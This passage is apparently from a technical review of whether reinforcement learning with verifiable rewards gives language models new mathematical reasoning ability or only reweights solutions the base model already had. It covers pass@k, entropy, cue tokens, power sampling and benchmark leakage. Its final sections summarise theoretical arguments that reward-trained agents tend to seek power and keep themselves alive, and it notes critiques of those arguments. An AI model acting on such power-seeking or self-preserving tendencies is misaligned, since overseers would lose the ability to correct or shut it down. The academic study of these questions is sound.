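Wu and colleagues took the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model from which ProRL had started and trained it with DAPO for 300 steps. Every 30 steps, they drew 256 responses to each problem in six mathematics benchmarks and compared the results with the starting model's, problem by problem. The counts for the 675 Olympiad problems were:

| Training step | Pass@256 | Gained | Lost |
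|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.0% | – | – |
| 30 | 86.7% | 13 | 22 |
| 120 | 86.5% | 13 | 23 |
| 210 | 82.8% | 9 | 44 |
| 300 | 79.7% | 5 | 61 |

Up to step 120, the change is hard to tell from noise. The model had gained 13 problems and lost 23, and two equally able models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight. Over the next 180 steps, the losses nearly tripled and the gains fell by more than half. By step 300, the model was again failing at least eight of the 13 problems it had gained by step 30.

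Coverage ended lower on five of the six benchmarks and stayed the same on AMC23. Wu and colleagues also report that coverage temporarily expanded on AIME 2025 and Minerva, but at its peak the model solved only one more problem on each than at the start, which is well within sampling error. The late decline is better supported, since Yue and colleagues' 450-step GRPO run also lost more coverage in each successive stretch of training.

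### Varied wording, uniform answers

Researchers often blame falling entropy for lost coverage, because a model that nearly always picks the same tokens rarely produces an unusual solution. Yue and colleagues had already found that raising the temperature to restore entropy brought back little coverage. Wu and colleagues give another reason to doubt the entropy explanation. They sampled 32 responses per question from five RLVR models and their starting models, and measured two kinds of entropy. Token entropy is the model's average uncertainty about the next token. Answer entropy measures how varied the 32 final answers are, regardless of how the responses are worded. It is zero if all 32 answers agree and about 3.5 if all differ.

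| Trained model | Accuracy | Token entropy | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 54.5% → 65.4% | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 43.0% → 61.3% | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 69.2% → 75.2% | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 69.2% → 74.7% | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 75.4% → 79.6% | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 |

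Answer entropy fell in every model, but token entropy rose in two of them. A model can vary its phrasing, or the order in which it checks its steps, and still reach the same answer every time, so high token entropy does not guarantee wide coverage. ProRL used a recipe designed to keep the output varied, and token entropy did rise, yet the trained model failed to solve more than 160 problems that its base model had solved.

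Answer entropy doesn't measure lost coverage either, because it can fall simply because a model becomes more accurate. If a model goes from 16 right answers out of 32, with the other 16 all different, to 29 right answers and three different wrong ones, the entropy falls from 2.08 to 0.41. This could happen on every problem without the model losing the ability to solve any of them.

### How a falling total can hide new solutions

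*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* offers overtraining as an explanation for when the losses occur. In its experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained for 20 epochs on about 7,500 MATH problems, with eight rollouts per problem. Between epochs 5 and 20, success on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%. On Minerva and the Olympiad problems, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

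Their explanation starts from the formula for pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate

k × (1 − p)^(k−1)

The rate at which pass@256 rises with p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is 256 when p is zero, about 20 when p is 0.01, and less than a trillionth when p is 1/8. Once a model solves a problem one time in eight, further training on it adds almost nothing to pass@256, but each update still changes weights that other problems depend on. Problems with seven or eight successes in eight rollouts made up 16% of the training signal early in the run and 64% by the end.

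The researchers call such updates overtraining and argue that they can't expand what the model can solve. This is true of the problem the model is practising, but practice on one problem can also help the model solve others. In Prakash and Buvanesh's graph experiments, practice on small graphs made the large ones solvable. Some training on problems the model can already solve may be necessary to expand what it can solve, even if too much of it reduces coverage.

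To see whether the trained model also solved problems that the base model had not, the team tracked 976 problems from AIME 2025, Minerva and the Olympiad collection. The base model failed 265 of them in all 256 tries. After two passes through the training data, the model solved 70 of these at least once. After 20 passes, it solved only 38 of those 265 and failed 152 of the 711 that the base model had solved. This left it with 114 fewer solved problems than the base model, a fall of 11.7 percentage points in pass@256. Such a fall therefore does not establish that training added nothing.

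Some of these gains are probably luck. If training had not changed the success probability on a problem, each success would be as likely to appear in the base model's 256 samples as in the trained model's. A single success would come from the trained model half the time, so it is weak evidence of a gain. Five successes would all come from the trained model about 3% of the time. Of the 38 gains, 21 rested on a single success and only three on five or more. The base model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times, so the evidence is strong for many more losses than gains.

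A second batch of samples from the base model would have been a useful control. The base model had solved 61 of the lost problems exactly once in 256 tries, so its success rate on many problems was close to the lowest that 256 tries could detect. Resampling it would probably have solved some of the 265 "unsolvable" problems without any training. The researchers write that training reached problems "the base model cannot reach at all", but 256 failed tries at a problem don't show that the model can never solve it.

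They also tested the cause more directly by training separate copies of the model, each updated only on problems with exactly zero, one, four or eight successes in eight rollouts. The copy updated only on problems with no successes ended with a higher pass@256 than the base model on the difficult benchmarks. Copies trained on problems with more successes tended to do progressively worse.

This is possible because the training recipe gave every wrong response a reward of −1, so the model learned to avoid the wrong answers it had sampled even when every rollout in a group failed. GRPO learns nothing from such a group, because it compares each response with the others in the group. Suppose a wrong response has probability 0.9 and a correct one has 0.001. If training lowers the wrong response's score until its probability is 0.5, softmax makes every other response five times as likely. The correct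 response then has probability 0.005, and pass@256 on that problem rises from 23% to 72%, although the model has never sampled a correct answer in training.

That is reweighting in the strict sense, and at a budget of 256 samples it could also count as expansion. How much the experiment expanded coverage is less certain, because the model can already solve many of the problems it failed in all eight rollouts. If it has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each try, it will fail eight times in a row 66% of the time, but it is almost sure to succeed at least once in 256 tries.

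### Which problems are most at risk

An ideal reweighting could not lower pass@k, so the losses must come from how real training departs from it. Zhou (2026) argues in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that coverage is most at risk on problems the base model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. Many groups of rollouts on these problems contain no correct solution to reinforce, while updates on easier problems keep changing the weights that produce the rare solutions. Easier problems yield enough successes to keep their solutions reinforced, and the base model has little coverage to lose on much harder ones.

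Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on Omni-MATH three times, using different random seeds. Average pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%, a pattern Zhou calls pass@k inversion. On the rarely solved problems alone, pass@256 fell by 39 points.

These figures need checking before anyone relies on them. Zhou gives an average of 201 lost problems overall but 654 among the rarely solved ones, and a subset can't contain more lost problems than the whole. The GRPO averages on Omni-MATH also match, to the decimal, those that Yue and colleagues published for a 150-step run, although Zhou describes runs of 1,000 steps. In the overtraining study, the base model had solved 120 of the 152 lost problems fewer than five times in 256 tries. This gives the argument some independent support, but it is only suggestive because sampling noise also produces apparent losses mainly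 among rarely solved problems.

### Losing the opening step

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, ask where in a response the variety disappears. (This is Qiancheng Zhou, not the Todd Zhou of the previous study.) A model might no longer start certain solutions, or it might start them but no longer be able to finish. To tell which happens, they used the number puzzle Countdown, because a program can list every valid solution.

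This allowed them to measure what they call solution coverage, the fraction of a puzzle's valid solutions that appear at least once in the model's samples. Expressions that differ only in the order of addition or multiplication count as one solution. The overall score is the average across puzzles. If the model finds three of a puzzle's ten solutions, its solution coverage on that puzzle is 0.3, whereas coverage in the sense used so far would count the puzzle as solved because one solution is enough.

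They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and also tested checkpoints from a public GRPO run, drawing 320 samples per puzzle.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 0.097 |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 0.337 |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 0.111 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 0.467 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 0.268 |

Coverage rose early in the PPO run, then lost much of the gain. Even at the end, the model solved more puzzles than the base model, which had rarely produced an answer in the required format. Zhou and Li therefore measure the loss from step 50, when the model had begun to use the format reliably. After that step, the model gained no new puzzles within 320 samples, and it lost 33 that it couldn't solve even with 2,048 samples each. On the 58 puzzles it solved both at step 50 and at the end, solution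 coverage fell from 0.564 to 0.286, so it was also finding fewer ways to solve them.

Zhou and Li grouped the solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and the first operator. For the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and the target 24, one group opens with "4 ×". The probability of solving a puzzle through a particular opening is

P(choosing the opening) × P(finishing correctly, given the opening)

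They then measured how training changed the probability of valid solutions written by their program. Between steps 25 and 275 of the PPO run, each token up to the first operator became about 90 times less likely on average, while each later token became about 25% less likely. The imbalance was similar in the GRPO run.

In the next test, the final PPO model had to finish solutions from a given opening. With a neutral prompt and no opening, it reached a valid solution from the chosen group 1.8% of the time. When the prompt ended with words such as "Let me try: 4 *", it did so 21.2% of the time. The step-50 model reached only 11.3% with the same kind of opening, so the model had become better at finishing these solutions but less likely to start them. Twenty-eight openings led to solutions at step 50 but never appeared in 320 samples at step 275. When given these openings, the final model finished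 correctly 52.9% of the time.

This is good evidence that the model had stopped choosing these solutions but could still carry them out. Countdown is an extreme case, though, because only six to ten tokens of calculation remain after the opening. A long mathematical proof has many more places to go wrong. On GSM8K and MATH500, Zhou and Li gave trained models first calculations that only the base model had used. The trained models then finished correctly 85.0% of the time on GSM8K and 71.3% on MATH500, so many abandoned approaches remained usable. In one GSM8K problem about cookies, the base model worked backwards from the final number in 10 of its 59 correct responses. The 7-billion-parameter SimpleRL-Zoo model never did so in 64 tries, and 53 of its responses set up the same equation.

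If the loss is mainly in the opening, restoring an earlier model's behavior there should recover some solutions. Asking the final model to try a different method had little effect. Blending the weights of its later layers with those from step 50 worked better. On 100 puzzles with 64 samples each, this raised solution coverage from 0.111 to 0.152 without lowering pass@1. Zhou and Li write in their conclusion that such methods restore up to 38% of solution coverage (their table gives 37%), but that is the increase relative to the final model's low score, not the share of lost coverage recovered. Drawing half the samples from the step-50 model and half from the final one raised solution coverage to 0.211 but cut pass@1 from 27.8% to 16.1%. Both methods recover lost solutions and are not evidence of new ones.

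RLVR does not always cause this narrowing. The 7-billion-parameter model in the openly released OLMo-3 family went through two other stages of fine-tuning before RLVR. The RLVR stage raised pass@1 from 50.8% to 61.3% and pass@64 from 78.4% to 82.8%, while the variety of first calculations fell only slightly. It is unclear from this comparison what preserved the variety, because the models differ in training data as well as in the order of the stages.

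### Larger rewards for rare successes

Several proposed remedies change how much each response or problem counts in training. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *AGPO*, adjust GRPO's advantages so that rare successes still earn the most but the values change more smoothly. They also subtract a further 1 from the advantage of every wrong response. With rewards r of +1 and −1, the advantage is

(r − mean) / √(variance + δ²), minus 1 if the response is wrong

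The constant δ prevents very large advantages when nearly all responses in a group get the same reward. The model gets no update from a group that is entirely correct, but it still learns to avoid the answers in a group that is entirely wrong.

On MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a pass@256 of 96.7% before training, 94.7% after GRPO and 96.6% after AGPO. AGPO therefore prevented the loss seen with GRPO but did not expand coverage beyond the base model's. Its larger reward for rare successes may not be the reason, since W-REINFORCE, which gives failures more weight than successes but ignores how rare the successes are, also reached 96.6%. On AIME 2024, AGPO exceeded the base model by 76.8% to 70.0%, but that is a difference of only about two problems out of 30.

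### Training on pass@k itself

Another approach is to make pass@k the training objective. Tang and colleagues first did this with reinforcement learning, according to *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026), and Walder and Karkhanis later extended the idea to graded rewards. The gradient for each problem is the ordinary gradient multiplied by k × (1 − p)^(k−1), the same rate as in the overtraining argument, where p is the model's chance of solving the problem in one attempt. With k = 8, a problem the model solves 10% of the time gets a weight of about 3.8, and one it solves 90% of the time gets a weight below 0.000001.

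This directs training away from problems the model has mastered, but when all eight rollouts fail, the estimated gradient is zero whatever the weight. On their hard problems, Qu and colleagues found that such an objective only slowed learning, though they had hoped it would reduce the competition between problems that already earn rewards and new ones.

The objective can also lower pass@1. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) attributes this to the extra weight the objective gives hard problems. An update that helps with those problems may make the model worse at easier ones, because both depend on the same parameters.

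Training on pass@k may not be the best way to raise pass@k, even at the value of k it targets. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares Walder and Karkhanis's method, set to optimise pass@16, with MaxRL, which combines the objectives for many values of k. MaxRL scored higher at every k, including 16. It maximises log p instead of p, where p is the probability of a correct answer. The gradient of log p equals the sum of the pass@k gradients, each divided by k, so rare successes count heavily without the need to choose a single k. The comparison is between two trained models, so it does not show whether either solved problems that the base model had missed.

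### Leaving some problems alone

The overtraining study suggests reducing or stopping updates on problems the model already solves often enough. Its method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, uses the number of successes in eight rollouts to estimate how much pass@16 would rise with more practice on a problem. Problems with no successes receive about 67% of the weight, those with one success about 23%, and those with four or more none. The table gives pass@256 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

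| Benchmark | Base model | REINFORCE | Boundary gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| Olympiad | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

On the three larger benchmarks, gating prevented nearly all of the loss and added almost nothing beyond the base model. The gain on AIME 2025 was three problems, from a single training run. Gating also had lower single-try accuracy than GRPO, with a pass@1 of 37.1% on the Olympiad problems compared with 39.6%. Stopping a related recipe, a version of W-REINFORCE, after five passes instead of 20 recovered part of the loss. This raised pass@256 on Minerva from 77.9% to 79.4% but lowered pass@1 from 38.9% to 36.0%.

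Zhou takes nearly the opposite approach to hard problems. Before training on a problem, the method samples eight responses from the frozen base model. If at least one is correct, it trains with ordinary GRPO. Otherwise, it applies only a KL penalty that keeps the model close to the base model on that problem, to protect solutions too rare for GRPO to reinforce. About 70% of the training problems receive only the penalty.

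Zhou reports that this raised pass@256 on Omni-MATH from GRPO's 68.3% to 73.0%, and pass@1 from 25.1% to 29.0%. Zhou describes the method as preserving coverage that the base model already had, but preservation alone could at best match the base model's pass@256 of 69.1%. If the figures are right, the trained model must also have solved some problems that the base model missed in 256 tries, most likely because training made very rare correct solutions more common. The gain of about four points over the base model needs replication, because the paper's other counts are inconsistent.

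## Tests of how much was already in the base model

If RLVR mostly increases how often a model produces solutions it could already find, a simpler change that teaches the model no mathematics should produce much of the same gain. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried several such changes. They fixed the first words of each response, sampled from the base model differently, added random noise to its weights, and trained it on rewards unrelated to the right answers. Each change came close to RLVR on at least one benchmark. But if a base model already solves nearly every problem in a benchmark within 16 tries, RLVR can add little there except reliability, so matching RLVR on that benchmark is weak evidence about harder problems.

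### Fixing the first two tokens

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) supplied the first two tokens of every response and let the base model write the rest, without changing its weights. This was the smallest intervention among these tests. (A different Wang led *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*)

To find a good opening, or cue, the researchers listed the 20 openings of one or two tokens that the model was most likely to produce on 30 MATH training problems. They sampled 16 continuations of each opening for every problem and chose the opening whose final answers agreed most often. This search uses no answer key. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose training data are public, the chosen opening was a full stop and a blank line followed by the word "Okay". When the researchers tested 500 openings on MATH-500, this one ranked eighth,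 about one point behind the best.

The table compares the base model with a version that its developers trained by reinforcement learning without any fine-tuning first.

| Benchmark | Base, pass@1 | Base with cue, pass@1 | RL-trained, pass@1 | Base with cue, pass@16 | RL-trained, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% | 95.4% | 97.6% |
| GSM8K | 45.1% | 85.9% | 60.5% | 97.7% | 97.2% |
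| AMC23 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% | 92.4% | 93.7% |
| Olympiad | 24.7% | 36.5% | 41.6% | 62.6% | 67.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% | 56.6% | 68.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8% | 22.7% | 30.0% | 44.2% | 57.1% |

On MATH-500, starting the base model's answer with a two-token cue worked slightly better than the training run. But the base model already solved 94.0% of those problems within 16 tries without the cue, so there was almost nothing left to gain except reliability. On the AIME, the cue recovered only 49% of the single-try gain from training on the 2024 problems and 60% on the 2025 problems. The trained model also solved about four more of the 30 problems from each year within 16 tries. The cue therefore doesn't account for everything training added, although 16 tries are too few to show that the extra problems were beyond the base model.

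Part of the cue's effect comes from a weak baseline. The prompt ends without a full stop, and several of the base model's most likely openings, such as "and" or "without", continue the instruction instead of starting a solution. Another likely opening, "Answer", leads to a short guess with no working. Training largely fixed this. In a 300-step GRPO run on MATH, the probability of the "Okay" opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65. After the first two tokens, the base and trained models made similar predictions when given the same text.

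What a model learns about openings can be specific to one prompt. Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model with GRPO. It scored 89.7% on MATH-500 with its training prompt but 54.3% with a differently worded one. Adding a cue to the second prompt raised the score to 92.4%. The base model scored 91.5% with the same prompt and cue.

### Where the cue comes from, and where it fails

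The method failed on Llama-3.1-8B. With the same prompt, 94% of its responses contained no answer the grader could extract, and no opening raised its accuracy above 2%. Four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 18.7%, and adding a cue then lowered it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained only two or three points because it already wrote out solutions without a cue.

Wang and colleagues traced the difference to training data. In the last stage of Olmo's pretraining, "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces, machine-written examples of long, self-correcting solutions. To test whether this association was the cause, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of the data and repeated that stage. Responses forced to open with "Chicken" were then correct on 37.2% of MATH-500 tries, up from 2.4% with the unedited data. In the same model, responses opening with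 "Okay" were correct on 38.3%, apparently because the model had learned the effect of "Okay" before that stage.

The cue works because the base model has already learned long-form reasoning by imitation. Results from Olmo are therefore weak evidence about what RLVR does for a model pretrained only on ordinary text. An ability "already in the base model" may be there because the developers trained the model on worked reasoning shortly before the reinforcement learning began.

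### Harder problems need more than an opening

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* repeats the test on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. GRPO had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's single-try accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised its accuracy to 13.2%, an increase equal to 35% of GRPO's gain.

To locate the rest, the researchers ran both models side by side. They used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet accuracy reached 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. When they used the base model's own top choice at the same positions, after the same opening, accuracy was 14.7%. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but imitating this habit with a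 rule that inserted "Wait" at set points cut the base model's accuracy to 4.5%.

Changing 4% of tokens means changing about 250 tokens in an average response. None of the replacements was the base model's first choice, so each had a probability of at most one half, and the chance that the base model would make all 250 by itself is below 10^−75. This shows why many small changes to token probabilities can add up to a response that the base model would almost never write. It is not an estimate of how rarely the base model succeeds, because most of the substitutions were paraphrases that probably didn't affect the answer.

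Success rates better measure how much the base model could already do. With 256 tries per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so training had not increased the number solved. The hybrid of the two solved 67.5%, significantly more than the trained model, though its lead over the base model could be chance. The trained model's later choices helped on hard problems, and an opening could not replace them.

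### Formatting first, reasoning later

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same changes inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. They trained one autoencoder on the starting model and its later checkpoints together, so that each feature kept the same meaning across all of them.

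In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, GRPO strengthened features for arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the markers around formulas. It weakened some features for the objects and units mentioned in the problem. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 steps.

To test whether these features mattered, Du and colleagues added them to the starting model's activity. Strict accuracy, which required the right answer inside the expected tags, rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the 17.5% reached through training. Lenient accuracy, which counted right answers with or without the tags, changed only modestly. Most of the early gain therefore came from putting answers inside the expected tags.

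When the team continued training for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, however, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. This gain cannot come from formatting alone, because the lenient score ignores the tags. Removing certain features badly hurt mathematical accuracy, but adding them to the starting model recovered little of the gain. The researchers infer that reasoning depends on a computation that the model sustains as it writes, which adding a fixed vector cannot supply.

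They then asked whether training had enabled the model to solve any problems it couldn't solve before. Using another small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they found 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers counted a problem as unsolved if the base model failed it once when choosing the most probable token at every step. With ordinary sampling, the base model got these problems right 23.5% of the time on average, so few of them were hard for it. Also, 29 successes out of 29 are consistent with the base model being unable to solve up to about 10% of such problems. The longer run used a different model, so the test does not show whether that run's extra reasoning ability was there from the start.

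### Sampling likelier responses

Another group of methods changes only how responses are drawn from the base model. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, reasoned that if RLVR merely sharpens the base model's distribution, one should be able to sharpen it directly. Their target is the power distribution, which gives a response y a probability proportional to

p(y)^α

where p is the base model's probability and α is greater than 1. They used α = 4. If one response is twice as likely as another under the base model, it is 16 times as likely under the power distribution.

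Lowering the sampling temperature also favours likely text, but it works one token at a time. Suppose a response can start with A or B. A leads to a single response with probability 0.4, and B leads to two responses with probability 0.3 each. With an exponent of 4, the power distribution gives A a weight of 0.4^4 and B a weight of 0.3^4 + 0.3^4, so 61% of samples start with A. Temperature sampling with the same exponent gives A a weight of 0.4^4 and B a weight of 0.6^4, so 84% of samples start with B, although each response that starts with B is less likely than the one that starts with A.

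Nobody can compute the power distribution exactly, because that would require summing over all possible responses, so Karan and Du approximate it with a method from statistical physics. The model writes a block of text, goes back to a random point, rewrites everything from there, and keeps or rejects the new version according to how likely each version is under the base model. It attempts ten such rewrites per block. The procedure needs no answer key, but it generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

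| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO on MATH | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling recovered 87% of GRPO's gain on MATH500, but lowering the temperature alone recovered 67%. Power sampling beat GRPO on HumanEval, but this is weak evidence about what reinforcement learning can do for code, because the GRPO model had trained only on mathematics. Given many tries on MATH500, power sampling solved more problems than the GRPO model and eventually about as many as the base model, so it avoided the usual loss of coverage but did not extend coverage beyond the base model's.

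Later work cast doubt on the theory behind the method but confirmed that it has some practical use. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a version that is 7 to 40 times faster and does at least as well in 13 of 16 tests. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that neither sampler reaches the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. They reproduced most of the gains with a much simpler procedure, which periodically keeps only the most probable of several partial responses. When they trained a model to match the power distribution closely, it did not reliably improve on low-temperature sampling.

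On the 120 AIME problems, power sampling gave no consistent improvement over ordinary decoding. With Qwen3-4B-Base, power sampling scored 9.6% on AIME 2024 and 13.8% on AIME 2025, while the GRPO model scored about 23% on each. Power sampling also produced more responses that ended in repetition or without an answer.

This is expected, because power sampling uses likelihood as a substitute for correctness. On an easy problem, the model's likeliest responses are mostly right. On a hard one, a common mistake may have a probability of 0.1 and the correct solution 0.01, and raising both to the fourth power increases the mistake's advantage from 10:1 to 10,000:1. A verifier would reward the correct solution even though it is rarer. Power sampling can therefore substitute for RLVR only where the base model already tends to be right, so its success on MATH500 largely reflects the base model's existing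 tendency to get those problems right.

### Random changes to the weights

*Neural Thickets* (2026) creates many variants of a model by adding random noise to its pretrained weights, keeps those that do best on the task, and takes a majority vote among their answers. For large models, the results were competitive with PPO and GRPO. In small models, useful variants were too rare for this kind of search to find.

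Random noise contains no mathematical knowledge, so any knowledge of the task must come from the pretrained weights or from choosing among the variants. Choosing the best of 1,000 variants, for example, adds at most 10 bits of information, far too little to encode a method of solving problems. This is good evidence that much of what GRPO achieved on those tasks was within easy reach of the pretrained model.

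This result is weaker evidence that the pretrained weights are surrounded by specialist models, as the paper proposes. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) added a fixed random bias to the model's next-token scores without changing the weights. With the same selection and voting, this did as well as or better than perturbing the weights on most reasoning tasks. The gains may therefore come from voting over varied answers, which ordinary sampling also allows. Voting helps only when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, so this method should struggle on the same hard problems as power sampling.

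### Rewards that ignore the answer

RLVR can improve a model's accuracy even when the rewards don't favor correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with randomly assigned rewards. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Rewarding wrong answers added 24.1 points, according to the first version of the paper. Random and wrong-answer rewards often failed to help models from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families.

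Random rewards should have no average effect, since every response is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability, breaks this symmetry. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with probability 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching it, while one with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Behaviours that are already common in the model can therefore become more common even when the reward is random. One such behaviour in Qwen2.5-Math is writing out a solution as computer code without running it, which rose from 65% of responses to over 90%.

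The size of the gain also depends on the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had reported much lower scores for the untrained model than standard evaluations gave. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when properly tested. Scores for the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 vary by nearly as much as the gain from random rewards: 49.6% in Karan and Du's test, 69.0% when they lowered the temperature, and 63.3% with Wang's prompt and settings.

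### Leaked benchmark problems

Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model reproduced any problem from a benchmark released after Qwen2.5, so Qwen was not simply good at guessing how a problem would end.

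Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic expressions from random numbers, which no model could have memorised, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. The team concludes that spurious rewards had helped Qwen recall leaked answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that training with spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieval.

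The leak is well established, but the arithmetic experiment doesn't prove that it caused the whole effect. Long calculations differ from competition problems in other ways, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that memory is not the only factor. It trained a partly pretrained OLMo 2 model with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. The outcome depended sharply on whether the prompt also included instructions for solving a mathematics problem, even though there was no problem to recall. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, describes the question as open. It cites a rival study that finds the clipping effect too small to matter and reports gains in models outside the Qwen family. The review also notes that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, which is newer than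 the models.

On the arithmetic problems, however, where memory could not help, only correct rewards improved the model's performance, and they raised it above what Wu and colleagues regard as the base model's ceiling. Wu and colleagues had earlier used pass@16, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 tries, as a plausible measure of that ceiling. The base model might solve more problems with more tries, so the result shows a large gain in reliability more clearly than a new ability.

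Leaked problems also affect the comparisons in which base models catch up after many samples. Given the first 60% of each problem, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which Yue and colleagues used in many of their tests, completed 21.2% of MATH-500 and 13.3% of AIME 2024 word for word, but none of AIME 2025. A base model that has seen a problem and its solution may eventually produce the right answer without being able to solve a new problem of the same difficulty. Its score at large k then overstates its ability before RLVR and leaves less room for RLVR to improve on it. Minerva is less exposed, since the same model completed only one of its 272 problems, and Yue and colleagues found one of the base models' largest leads on that benchmark.

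## How far reward can redirect a pretrained model

Whether or not RLVR gives a model new abilities, the choice of reward may change what the model does with the abilities it already has. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) call a training process retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if a single rearrangement of the rewards turns every case in which it favours A into one in which it favours B. In their simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, an agent can die to a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. If it always picks the ending with the highest reward, it survives under four of the six ways to assign the rewards 10, 5 and 0. They generalise this count in a theorem and conclude that retargetable agents tend to stay alive and keep their options open under most rewards, which they call seeking power. In *What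 power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) criticises arguments of this kind.

If an agent favours A under some reward, the theorem requires its behaviour to change when the reward changes. An agent that chose an ending at random would meet the definition trivially, because it favours the larger set under every reward.

Whether a training process is retargetable depends on how well it explores. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the reinforcement-learning algorithm DQN never learns to leave the first room, so, as Turner and Tadepalli point out, rewards for items in other rooms cannot affect what it learns. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms finds a sword there, and swapping the sword's reward with that of a key in the first room makes the agent leave the room to fetch the sword.

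### Two rewards, one training run

Applying the same reasoning to how GRPO works gives an exact statement about it. This is an inference, since Turner and Tadepalli do not discuss language models.

In GRPO, the reward function affects training only through the rewards it gives to sampled responses. If two runs start from the same weights and use the same random numbers, and their reward functions agree on every response sampled during training, the runs produce identical models, even if the functions disagree on all other responses. Both runs sample the same first batch, compute the same advantages and make the same update, so they also sample the same second batch, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

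If the two runs used different random numbers, they would differ by chance. But changing the reward function could change the probability of any result by at most the probability that a run samples a response that the two functions score differently.

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) makes a similar point informally. Some theorems guarantee that a learner will find the best-rewarded behaviour, but only if it explores enough. A person who never tries a drug, for example, does not become addicted to it, however rewarding it would have been.

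The argument covers only what a model learns through reward values. If the prompt describes how the grader works, changing that description can change the model's responses before any of them receives a reward.

### What a million rollouts can reach

How much this limits a developer depends on how rare the desired behaviour is. If each response shows the behaviour independently with a fixed probability, the chances are as follows.

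| Probability per response | Expected appearances in 1 million rollouts | Chance of at least one in 1 million | Chance of at least one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| One in a million | 1 | 63% | Almost 100% |
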